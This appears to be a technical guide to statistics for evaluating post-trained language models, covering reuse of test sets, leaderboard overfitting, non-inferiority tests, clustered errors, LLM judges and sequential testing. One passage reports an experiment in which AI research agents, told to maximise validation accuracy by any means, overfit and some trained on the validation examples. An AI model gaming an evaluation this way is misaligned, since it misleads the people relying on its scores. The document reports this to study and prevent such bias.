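The best single list gains much less because the submitter wrote all the lists before seeing any scores. For k submissions fixed in advance and a test of n questions, a standard bound says that

probability that any score is wrong by more than ε ≤ 2k exp(−2ε²n)

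With 1,000 questions, one submission's score is within 4.3 points of its true value at least 95 per cent of the time. With the same probability, all the scores are within 6.4 points for 100 submissions and within 8.0 points for 10,000. The error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, k.

This bound doesn't cover the majority vote, which depends on the earlier scores. Blum and Hardt note in *The Ladder* (2015) that the error of an ordinary competition leaderboard can grow with √k, where k is the number of submissions, when people adapt to its scores, so a hundred times as many submissions multiplies the possible error by ten.

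### Measuring the leak in bits

Nobody develops a language model by submitting random answers, so a team needs a way to judge milder kinds of test suite reuse. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) does this by counting the possible results the team could have seen. If the team's past results fit into b bits, there are at most 2ᵇ possible sets of results, and so at most 2ᵇ policies it could submit next. If each policy has a probability β of getting a misleading score, the probability that the submitted one does is at most 2ᵇβ.

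Russo and Zou bound the average error in *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015). When someone uses data to choose which result to report,

selection bias ≤ σ√(2I)

where σ measures the noise in each score and I is the information, in nats, that the choice carries about the data. The formula has the same form as the limit σ√(2K) on the gain from K nats of optimisation. For a pass rate on n prompts, σ is at most 1/(2√n), which is 1.6 points for 1,000 prompts. One bit is 0.69 nats.

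| What the team has seen from 1,000 prompts | Bits, at most | Limit on the average bias |
|---|---|---|
| One accept-or-reject decision | 1 | 1.9 points |
| One exact count of passes | 10 | 5.9 points |
| Ten exact counts | 100 | 19 points |
| A list of the prompts passed and failed | 1,000 | No useful limit |

These bounds are worst cases, but the actual bias is sometimes not far below them. Choosing the best of 20 fixed checkpoints uses at most ln 20, or 3.0 nats, of information. With 500 prompts, the bound is 5.5 points, and the exact bias is 4.2 points if the checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent.

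The information from successive looks at the data adds up. Russo and Zou therefore suggest setting an information budget before the analysis, based on the size of the dataset and the bias the analyst will tolerate, and counting each query against it. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) reviews many results based on the same principle.

### The reusable holdout

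Dwork and colleagues also designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that answers many questions about a hidden dataset while revealing little of it. Its owner sets a threshold, a noise level and a budget. The analyst has a training set to explore freely and can reach the hidden holdout set only through the algorithm, which works as follows:

1. The analyst submits a function that gives every example a value between 0 and 1, such as whether a model answers it correctly.
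2. The algorithm computes the function's average on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. If the two averages differ by less than the threshold, to which the algorithm adds random noise, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two agree.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with noise added, and takes one unit from the budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

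With a threshold of 4 points, if a model scores 70 per cent on the training set and 69 on the holdout set, the analyst sees the training score of 70. If a model scores 78 and 70, the analyst sees a figure near 70 and learns that much of the model's apparent advantage did not carry over to the holdout set. For a post-trained policy, the selection prompts could take the place of the training set.

The number of queries that the algorithm can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than the square of that size. The illustrative team can't work out from these growth rates how many queries are safe with 1,000 prompts. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) recommends using methods of this kind to form hypotheses and a separate holdout to confirm them before publication. This would also suit the illustrative team,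 which could use Thresholdout during development and a separate holdout for final acceptance.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where entrants mostly need to know whether they have beaten the best result so far. It measures loss, such as the share of wrong answers, and has a step size η:

1. The algorithm starts with a best loss of infinity.
2. It computes the loss of each new submission on the hidden test.
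3. If that loss is lower than the recorded best by more than η, it rounds the new loss to the nearest multiple of η, records it as the new best and announces it.
4. Otherwise, it announces the old best again.

Suppose the Ladder uses a step of 0.02 and receives four submissions in turn, with losses of 0.401, 0.393, 0.363 and 0.352. It returns scores of 0.40, 0.40, 0.36 and 0.36. The second and fourth entrants learn only that they haven't improved by enough.

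The Ladder limits overfitting because only a small number of announcement histories are possible. Loss can't fall below zero and every new record lowers it by roughly a full step η, so there can be only about 1/η records. The timing and value of each record determine everything the Ladder announces. Blum and Hardt count the possible histories and apply the bound for fixed submissions to all the models that could arise. With a suitable step, the error is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so it depends on the logarithm of the number of submissions, k, even though entrants adapt.

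This guarantee is weak for small tests. With 1,000 items and 100 submissions, the published formula allows an error of about 33 points at 95 per cent confidence, even with the best step size. The Ladder did much better in practice, showing only a small bias under an attack that quickly distorted an ordinary leaderboard. On real submissions to a contest on the competition site Kaggle, its leaderboard didn't differ significantly from Kaggle's own, although that contest had shown little overfitting.

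*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reduces the feedback to one bit, which records whether a submission beat the best so far. It allows 50 submissions and stops after seven improvements, so the seventh can follow about 14 million different histories, or 24 bits. With 5,000 test examples, the paper's simpler bound is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. With the illustrative team's 1,000 acceptance prompts, the bounds would be 5.3 and 10.5 points.

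### Why heavily used benchmarks have held up

Researchers have tuned image classifiers against the ImageNet test for years, so its scores could in theory be badly inflated. Recht and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by repeating the original collection process to build new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models kept nearly the same order, and improvements on the old tests largely carried over to the new ones. If tuning had caused most of the fall, the later models' gains should have been smaller on the new tests. More likely, the new images differed from the old ones despite the matching procedure. Bertran and colleagues cite a later analysis of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that also found little serious overfitting.

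One reason may be that models trained for the same benchmark make similar mistakes. Luck then raises or lowers all their scores together, as it does for checkpoints that answer the same selection prompts, and has less effect on which model scores highest.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of a single search. They trained 36,000 models, covering eight architectures on each of five benchmarks, with 30 runs per architecture and 30 random settings per run. In each run, they compared the test scores of the model that did best on validation and the model that did best on the test. Choosing on the test inflated accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, 0.7 to 1.6 on a small artificial image task and 1.0 to 1.6 on MRPC, a test of recognising paraphrases. On CIFAR-10, both methods picked the same model in nearly half the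 runs. The ranking of architectures didn't change on three benchmarks, and one neighbouring pair swapped places on each of the other two.

Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set is fairly harmless if everyone does it, and that researchers should report it openly. That reasoning doesn't apply to a post-optimisation experiment, which compares a tuned policy with a base policy that nobody has tuned. A 1.5-point inflation would count entirely as improvement. They also acknowledge that random search is a weak form of reuse, because it doesn't use one result to decide what to try next.

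Another possible reason is that successful methods are simple to describe. Bertran and colleagues tested this with research agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus. An explorer agent improved a model by consulting a validation set, and another agent summarised its strategy in a short prompt. A fresh agent then tried to reproduce the result from the prompt and the training data, without seeing the validation set. Across eight datasets, the fresh agent matched the explorer on 38 of 41 improved models using prompts of at most 32 tokens, allowing a shortfall of up to 5 per cent. With an empty prompt, it matched only the explorer's first attempt. Giving the explorer one-bit feedback instead of exact scores did not reduce its final performance on any dataset.

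The agents could still overfit when the researchers encouraged it. They gave explorers the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy by any means. The explorers produced 102 improved models, of which 38 did over 10 per cent better on validation than on held-out data. Some had trained on the validation examples. Fresh agents with 128-token prompts couldn't reproduce the advantage in any of those 38 cases, and failed in 6 of the other 64.

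These results suggest an easy way to check a policy's gain. If someone can rebuild it from a short description of the method, it probably doesn't depend on the quirks of the test. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, the bound on overfitting for a 32-token prompt is about 20 points. The validation sets had at least 5,000 examples or, for language modelling, 5 million tokens. With that much data, there is little chance variation to exploit, so these experiments are weaker evidence about a suite of a few hundred prompts.

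### Small tests in self-improvement loops

Systems that improve themselves often propose changes to their own instructions, score them on a small set of tasks and keep the best one if it beats the current version. Many changes are harmful, but some of these look good by chance. For example, if every change lowers accuracy by 5 points and each measured gain has a standard error of 5 points, 16 per cent of changes will look like improvements, and these will appear to add 2.6 points on average.

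In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for up to 20 rounds, with four candidates per round. They used the same items to select candidates in every round and kept 600 other items to measure real accuracy. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39 per cent of candidates were real improvements, depending on the model and task.

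The design and hypotheses of the main study were written down before the first run, but the analysis script was archived ten minutes after the start, when 16 of 336 runs had finished. When loops selected on 16 items, their final selection scores were 13 to 20 points higher than their accuracy on the held-out items. With 256 items, the gap shrank to between 1 and 5 points. On Banking77, a task of sorting bank customers' requests, the reported gain for loops with 16 items was 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a change well within chance.

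The problem remained when a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from good instructions. Hu and Tang also found the problem in the validation scores of GEPA, a published prompt optimiser, when they started GEPA from its own best program. TREC in the table is a test of classifying questions.

| System and task | Reported gain, 16 items | Real gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | Real gain, 256 items |
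|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B loop, TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B loop, Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

A larger selection set made the reported results more accurate but didn't always produce better systems. In the main study, held-out gains on TREC rose from about 14 points with 16 items to between 20 and 24 with 256. Gains on school mathematics did not grow significantly, and GEPA's gains didn't grow on either task in the table.

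Stricter rules for accepting a change didn't help either. Requiring a statistically significant improvement reduced the real gain on TREC by 7.4 and 12.3 points for the two models tested, because it also rejected good changes. Choosing a candidate on half the items and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points below the simple rule, a difference that could be due to chance. Hu and Tang suggest that when a candidate wins partly by luck, later candidates have to beat its inflated score, which makes the simple rule stricter than it looks.

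A small audit made the reported gain more accurate but did not fix the search. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. The audit took a tenth as many evaluations as the loop, removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7.

### Reporting the winner of a search

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied what to report after a search for good prompts has finished. Their method, SIREN, freezes the shortlist of candidate prompts and randomly splits a pool of questions that the search didn't use into two halves. It uses one half to weight each candidate and the other to score the weighted shortlist. It averages the results over ten splits and calculates a confidence interval that accounts for the selection.

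One experiment compared SIREN with reporting the highest score on the whole pool, using eleven open models, mathematics and law questions, two search methods and four budgets. The highest score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value on average, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of it. SIREN also correctly showed whether the tuned system beat the default prompt in 167 of 176 cases, compared with 109 for the highest score.

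The comparison favours SIREN because SIREN weights the candidates almost equally and the reference value uses the same weights. Two prompts that score 30 and 35 per cent, for example, get 49 and 51 per cent of the weight, so SIREN estimates something close to the shortlist's average. Part of the apparent bias in the winner's score is therefore the winner's real advantage over the other candidates, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that different reporting rules account for some of the gap. The illustrative team will release a single checkpoint, so it needs that checkpoint's own score on new prompts.

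### More detailed feedback, more leakage

The Ladder works because only a limited number of submissions can set a new record. This protection can fail when a test has several criteria. Suppose three successive policies score 90, 60 and 10 per cent on accuracy, and 10, 60 and 90 per cent on completeness. If both criteria count equally, the second policy sets a new record and the third doesn't. But each policy is the best under some choice of weights, so a leaderboard that lets users choose the weights has to reveal something about all three.

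Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that, with a fixed number of criteria, the test size needed for a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k. Once the number of criteria is proportional to log k, the required size grows with √k, as it does for unrestricted adaptive questions. The √k growth remains even if the leaderboard names only an approximate winner and gives no scores.

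They also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. They submitted systems that sent each question at random to one of two real models, then combined the promising systems by majority vote, much as with the random lists of answers. In one version, the leaderboard showed a total score only when it was a new record. In the other, it showed a system's score on every task unless an earlier system had done at least as well on all of them and better on one. In 90 per cent of trials, the gap between reused and held-out scores was no larger than the figure in the table. A false winner is a system that beat all the real models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

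| Benchmark | Gap, total only | Gap, task scores | False winners, total only | False winners, task scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.9 points | 6.4 points | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 7.2 | 10.5 | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 2.0 | 4.6 | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 3.5 | 11.9 | 61% | 100% |

The attack used 32,768 submissions, or 2,048 for LiveBench, and none of the final systems came first on held-out questions in any of the 250 trials per benchmark. Few teams would deliberately submit so many candidates, but an automated search could. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into this weakness. Requiring a larger improvement before releasing a result made false winners less common. With a half-point margin on HELM Capabilities, they fell to 67 per cent with task scores and 8 per cent with totals, but larger margins can also conceal real improvements.

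A score for each criterion in the acceptance rubric would be feedback of this kind. The team would learn more about how to fix its policy, but the prompts would become less useful for testing the next one.

### Rules for consulting a test suite

The number of prompts largely determines how often a team can use a suite. To keep the average bias below a guaranteed 2 points under the bound σ√(2I), the illustrative team can already have seen one accept-or-reject decision from its 1,000 prompts, or four from 4,000, before it tests another candidate. So in principle it could test a second candidate after the first failed. But a possible bias of 1.9 points is too large when the real gain may be only 3 or 4, so the team uses its acceptance set once.

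Few teams can write new prompts for every check, and many keep a regression suite, which they rerun after each change to catch new faults. The suite's custodian logs every query and sets a limit in advance on how many are allowed. Any result that could influence a later choice counts as a query, including the score of a failed run or a colleague's quick check. The log has to cover everyone who uses the suite. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test size the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant holds, so ten people who share their results could get around a limit set for each person.

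The custodian also gives only coarse feedback. A yes-or-no answer is safest, and a total rounded to the nearest 5 points is much safer than an exact score for each criterion. *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2023) covers queries that each use a small random sample of the data. Its bound on how much a query reveals about the data is proportional to the number of possible answers, so the bound is about 50 times higher for a score with 101 possible values than for a yes or no.

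The team sets aside audit prompts that it never uses for selection, and scores the starting policy and the latest one on them at the end of a round. If the two policies get different verdicts on 20 per cent of prompts, the measured gain has a standard error of 5.6 percentage points with 64 prompts and 2.0 with 500. Once the team changes its plans because of an audit, those prompts become selection data, and the next audit needs new ones.

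When the log reaches its limit, or scores on the suite and the audit differ by more than a margin set in advance, the custodian retires the suite. The team can then read all its prompts and use them for diagnosis or training. The ImageNet results show that a new suite can be harder than the old one even when people build it the same way, so the team should score both the base policy and the current release on both suites. If both policies score 12 points lower on the new suite, its prompts are probably just harder. If the current release drops by 12 points and the base policy by only 5, the team has probably been tuning against the old suite.

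## The final acceptance test

The team sends the custodian, who holds 1,000 sealed prompts, only the checkpoint it chose at 4 nats. The checkpoint and the base policy answer every prompt, and a new group of graders compares each pair of answers blind. The primary measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which the graders prefer the checkpoint's answer.

The team compares the checkpoint with the base policy because it has nothing else in service. A team that already runs an assistant should compare the checkpoint with that assistant, since beating an older base policy doesn't justify replacing a better model.

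Before the custodian opens the set, the team registers what each result will lead to:

- **Accept** if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the win rate lies wholly above 50 per cent, and the checkpoint is no worse than the base policy, within a stated margin, on each of three guarded measures: unsafe answers, serious factual errors and needless refusals.
- **Reject** if the interval lies wholly below 55 per cent, which the team considers the smallest win rate worth a release, or if the results show that a guarded measure has worsened by more than its margin.
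- **Inconclusive** in every other case.

The base policy stays in service after a rejection or an inconclusive result, but only an inconclusive result may justify a larger test of the same checkpoint on new prompts.

### How small a gain the test can detect

If the two policies are equally good, the win rate over 1,000 independent prompts has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. A two-sided test at the 5 per cent level requires a result at least 1.96 standard errors from 50 per cent, so the checkpoint needs at least 531 wins. This is a superiority test, because it can show only that the checkpoint is better. When there is no true difference, the checkpoint passes about 2.5 per cent of the time and looks significantly worse about as often.

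If the true win rate is 55 per cent, the checkpoint has about an 89 per cent probability of reaching the required 531 wins. This probability is the power of the test. The table covers only the win rate, not the guarded measures.

| True win rate | Accept | Inconclusive | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 8% | 89% |
| 52.5% | 36% | 27% | 36% |
| 55% | 89% | 8% | 3% |

Detecting smaller gains takes far more prompts. The team would need about 4,900 to detect a true win rate of 52 per cent with 80 per cent power.

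### Prompts from the same source

These figures assume that every prompt is independent. The team kept whole conversations together when it split its data, so its acceptance set might hold 250 conversations of four prompts each. If the checkpoint handles one prompt in a conversation well, it will probably handle the others well too, and each extra prompt then adds less information. With m prompts per source and a correlation ρ between their results, the effective sample size is

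n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With four prompts per source and a within-source correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 prompts give only as much information as 625 independent ones (1,000/1.6). The power at a true win rate of 55 per cent falls from 89 to 71 per cent. If the custodian ignores the grouping and still accepts at 531 wins, the probability of accepting a checkpoint that is no better rises from 2.5 to 6 per cent.

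Keeping only one prompt from each conversation would make matters worse, because 250 independent prompts give a power of only 35 per cent. The team should keep all the prompts and calculate the standard error correctly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a paired comparison:

SE = (1/n) √ Σ (sum of dᵢ − d̄ within each source)²

Here dᵢ is the difference between the two policies on prompt i, and d̄ is the average difference. The formula sums the deviations from d̄ within each source before squaring, so the standard error is larger when deviations within a source have the same sign.

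The correction can be large. Miller compared the two calculations on tests of Anthropic's models. For DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, so its 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent questions would. For MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88.

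Errors of this size appear to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 per cent too small. With standard errors that small, a test at a nominal 5 per cent level would falsely show a significant difference between equally good models 24 to 43 per cent of the time.

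### Ties, repeated answers and training seeds

Graders will call some pairs a tie. Dropping ties gives a different win rate from counting each as half a win, so any rule based on the size of the difference has to specify which method to use. The choice barely affects the test of whether any difference exists, because both methods depend on how many more wins than losses there are. The illustrative team counts each tie as half a win, because users who can't tell two answers apart have gained nothing from the new one.

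Ties also reduce power. If graders rate 30 per cent of pairs as ties and prefer the checkpoint in 55 per cent of the rest, the power with 1,000 independent prompts falls to 75 per cent.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the custodian may draw several from each policy. If there are four answers to each of 1,000 prompts, the 4,000 results are not independent. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, warns that treating them as independent understates the standard error. The custodian should average the results for each prompt and analyse the 1,000 averages.

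Repeated answers help most when a policy is inconsistent on individual prompts. In one of Miller's worked examples, the smallest difference that a 198-question test can reliably detect is 13.2 percentage points when each model answers every question once, and 7.5 points when each answers ten times. No number of repeats can remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Miller also advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise. In his true-or-false example, a temperature of zero triples the variance between questions. It is also not the setting users will get.

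The acceptance test supports a claim about this checkpoint but not about the method that produced it, because adding prompts or repeating answers does not reduce the variation between training seeds.

### No worse on the guarded measures

A checkpoint can win 55 per cent of comparisons by being more helpful while also giving more dangerous answers. Finding no significant increase in unsafe answers is a poor reason to release it, because a small or noisy test can miss a real increase. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that a non-significant difference is consistent both with equal performance and with too little data.

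A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new policy. The team states a margin, the largest decline it would tolerate, and the checkpoint passes only if the results rule out a larger one. If D is the measured change in the share of acceptable answers, SE its standard error and ε the margin, the two rules are

no detected harm: D + 1.96 SE ≥ −ε

non-inferiority: D − 1.96 SE ≥ −ε

Suppose the margin is 2 points, but the checkpoint's true share of safe answers is 4 points below the base policy's, and graders give the two policies different safety verdicts on 6 per cent of prompts. The first rule releases this checkpoint about a quarter of the time with 1,000 prompts and about 87 per cent of the time with 100, because the wider interval makes harm harder to detect. The non-inferiority rule releases it less than 1 per cent of the time in both cases.

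*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) reports simulations of both rules for an updated model that had to avoid harm in 32 categories, or slices, with 512 examples in each. One slice had declined slightly beyond its margin. The rule that blocks release only when it detects harm released the model in 99.7 per cent of trials, while the non-inferiority test released it in 2.6 per cent. The excess decline was tiny, so release would have done little damage in this simulation, but the first rule offers no protection against larger declines when data are scarce.

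The team has to choose the margin before seeing the results. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses 2 points for accuracy because its paired comparisons can't establish anything smaller, and recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action has serious consequences. A safety margin shouldn't be based on the size of the test. If an assistant gives a million answers a day, a 2-point rise in the unsafe rate means 20,000 more unsafe answers daily. The team should decide how large an increase it could defend to its users, then work out how many prompts it needs to test for that margin.

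The next table gives the probability that a checkpoint exactly as safe as the base policy passes one guarded measure with 1,000 independent prompts if, as before, the two policies get different verdicts on 6 per cent of them.

| Margin | Probability of passing |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 25% |
| 2 points | 73% |
| 3 points | 97% |

With a margin of 1 point, the test would need about 6,300 prompts for this checkpoint to pass 90 per cent of the time. If ordinary prompts rarely invite unsafe answers, a separate sealed set of risky prompts will reveal more than a larger sample of ordinary ones.

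A team whose superiority test has failed may switch to a non-inferiority test only if it registered a margin for the win rate in advance. Drug regulators have long dealt with this kind of switch. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is meant to replace separate documents on switching between the two tests and on choosing margins.

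### Every condition, not any condition

The example team has four conditions, one for the win rate and three for the guarded measures. Requiring the checkpoint to meet all four has very different consequences from accepting it if it meets any one.

In a drug trial, an endpoint is an outcome that the trial measures. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), a useless drug tested on ten independent endpoints has about a 22 per cent chance of a false success if success on any one endpoint is enough. Requiring success on every endpoint keeps the false-success rate from rising but makes real successes harder to demonstrate. For example, two independent endpoints with 80 per cent power each have only 64 per cent power together.

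| Independent conditions | False acceptance if any one is enough | Power if all must pass, at 90% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 90% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 81% |
| 4 | 9.6% | 66% |
| 10 | 22.4% | 35% |

Zhang and colleagues give a short proof that a team which requires a checkpoint to meet every condition doesn't have to make each test stricter to account for running several. A checkpoint that should be rejected truly fails at least one condition. To be accepted, it has to pass the test for that condition by luck, which happens at most 2.5 per cent of the time. Requiring it to pass the other tests as well can't raise that chance, even if the test results are correlated.

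Requiring a checkpoint to pass all four tests severely reduces this team's power. If the tests were independent, a checkpoint with a true win rate of 55 per cent and no change on the guarded measures would pass all four only about 35 per cent of the time with 2-point margins, and 82 per cent with 3-point margins. With 2,000 prompts, the team could keep the stricter 2-point margins and still reach 86 per cent, so a team should make this calculation before splitting its data. This team has already split its prompts and therefore registers 3-point margins, which is a real concession. It must not recover the lost power by relaxing the significance level of each test, which the FDA rejects for drug trials.

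Zhang and colleagues' experiments with real data show how demanding such a rule can be. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and required that accuracy fall by no more than 3 points on any digit. In one version, further training on all ten digits raised average accuracy from 94.8 to 95.9 per cent, but no candidate passed the release test in any of five runs. Each digit had only 35 to 37 test examples, and the test used a bound that assumes almost nothing about the scores. With so few examples, the bound allows for an error of about 40 points. Reducing that to 2 points would take about 15,000 examples per digit.

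The usual normal approximation needs far fewer examples, but it can be inaccurate when the two policies get different verdicts on only a few prompts. For pass-or-fail measures, the exact McNemar test used in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* is safer. It considers only the prompts on which one policy passes and the other fails, and calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven if each policy were equally likely to be the one that passes. Because it tests only whether the policies differ, the custodian also needs a confidence interval for the difference in pass rates to compare with the margin.

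### The prompts in the set and the prompts outside it

The confidence interval depends on whether the team wants to know how well the checkpoint answers these 1,000 prompts or how well it would answer all the prompts they were sampled from. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy.

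Only the answers can vary in a measurement of benchmark accuracy, since the questions are fixed. A measurement of generalized accuracy is also uncertain because another sample of questions could have been easier or harder. Miller's example of questions whose difficulty varies evenly from impossible to certain success shows how much this matters. For a test of 1,000 questions, the standard errors are:

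| Answers per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 points | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.9 |

With enough repeated answers, a team could be very confident of a tiny difference on the fixed test and still not know whether it would hold on other questions. Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

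Keller and colleagues also estimate generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models. In the simplest form,

ln[p/(1 − p)] = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

where p is the probability of a correct answer, and the difficulties are assumed to be a random sample from a bell curve. By analysing all the models' answers together, this method learns which questions are hard, and it often gives narrower intervals than simple averages do. It needs more assumptions, although the evaluator can check some of them against the data.

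The same analysis can help a team decide whether to collect more questions or more answers to each question. A group of models averaged about 83 per cent on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult problems. Results varied more from question to question on the table-reading task, so new questions would do more to reduce the uncertainty in a test like that. On the task about spotting invalid arguments, the models were less consistent when they answered the same question again, so repeated answers would help more there.

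The example team needs generalized accuracy (here, a generalized win rate) because its users will send new prompts. Benchmark accuracy suits a fixed regression suite, which only checks whether a change broke something it covers. Neither measure accounts for a change in what users ask, so an interval computed on prompts from this year's users doesn't describe the checkpoint's performance for a different group next year.

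### Combining many model verdicts with fewer human ones

According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), many model labels give a precise answer that may be wrong, while a few human labels give an unbiased answer that may be too imprecise. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both kinds of label.

Suppose a model judges all 1,000 pairs and prefers the checkpoint in 62 per cent. People judge a random 250 of the pairs and prefer the checkpoint in 54 per cent, while the model prefers it in 61 per cent of the same 250. The combined estimate is

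54 + λ(62 − 61)

The second term adjusts for the fact that the 250 pairs are slightly less favourable to the checkpoint than the whole set. The weight λ depends on how well the model's verdicts track the human ones. If λ is 1, the estimate is 55 per cent. If the model's verdicts don't track the human ones at all, λ should be 0, which leaves the human result of 54 per cent. The model's raw figure of 62 per cent is higher than both, mostly because the model is biased towards the checkpoint.

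Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels the combination is worth:

effective labels = h / [1 − ρ²(1 − h/N)]

Here h is the number of human labels, N the number of pairs the model judged, and ρ the correlation between the model's verdicts and the human ones. With 250 human labels and 1,000 pairs, a ρ² of 0.4 gives 357 effective labels and a ρ² of 0.2 gives 294. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and concludes from simulations that a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 isn't worth using.

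A capable model can fall below that threshold when it predicts preferences. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with the human verdict on 68 per cent of comparisons between chatbots. If there were no ties and each side won half the time, that agreement would imply a ρ² of about 0.13. Adding the model's predictions to 250 human labels would then be only as informative as having 278 human labels.

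The correction is still needed when a judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated judges with systematic biases and ran ordinary significance tests on their raw scores. For ratings on a scale, false positives were most common when agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers conventionally call almost perfect. This is probably because a consistent judge's scores contain little random noise, so the difference caused by its bias is more likely to be statistically significant. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but one judge with agreement of 0.81 still produced false positives about 37 per cent of the time.

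The method requires the custodian to choose the pairs for human grading at random. Sending people only the pairs on which the model seemed unsure would make the formula invalid, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of the method assume a sampling scheme that doesn't depend on earlier verdicts. People must also grade both policies' answers to the same prompts, and nobody may adjust the judge using the pairs that supply the correction. Arawjo counts even an informal change to the judge's instructions, made after reading its disagreements with people, as a breach of this rule.

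A model judge would save the illustrative team little. Even at a ρ² of 0.4, combining its grades with 250 human labels would give a power of only 47 per cent at a true win rate of 55 per cent. The team should have people grade all 1,000 pairs. A judge is more useful when there are many more prompts than people can grade. With 10,000 prompts, 1,000 human labels and the same ρ², the combined estimate would be about as precise as one from 1,562 human labels alone.

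### Looking at the results before the end

Grading 1,000 pairs takes time, so the custodian might want to check the results after every 200 and stop once the difference is significant. Each extra check raises the probability of a false positive. If the policies are equally good and the custodian uses the ordinary 5 per cent test at each of the five checks, the probability of at least one significant difference is about 14 per cent. Half of these false positives favour the checkpoint, so the rate of false acceptances rises from 2.5 to about 7 per cent.

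Statisticians solve this problem by dividing the permitted error among the planned looks, which they call error spending. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a widely used scheme in 1979 that requires very strong evidence at the first look and relaxes the threshold as results accumulate.

| Pairs graded | Win rate needed, ordinary test | Win rate needed, O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 56.9% | 66.1% |
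| 400 | 54.9% | 58.1% |
| 600 | 54.0% | 55.4% |
| 800 | 53.5% | 54.0% |
| 1,000 | 53.1% | 53.2% |

The O'Brien–Fleming thresholds keep the overall rate of false acceptances at 2.5 per cent and reduce power by less than one percentage point. If the true win rate is 55 per cent, the custodian has a more than 40 per cent chance of stopping by the 600th pair.

The original scheme requires a fixed number of equally spaced looks. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets replaced the fixed schedule with a function that states how much error the test may have spent by any point. If t is the share of the planned pairs graded so far, a version that closely follows O'Brien–Fleming is

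error spent = 2 − 2Φ(2.24/√t)

This allows 0.04 per cent by the 400th pair, 0.4 per cent by the 600th, 1.2 per cent by the 800th and 2.5 per cent at the end. If the graders have finished 450 pairs when the custodian looks, the custodian calculates the threshold from the error allowed by then. The timing of a look must not depend on the results so far.

The custodian may also stop the test early if the checkpoint has little chance of passing. This can't increase false acceptances, since it only turns possible acceptances into failures.

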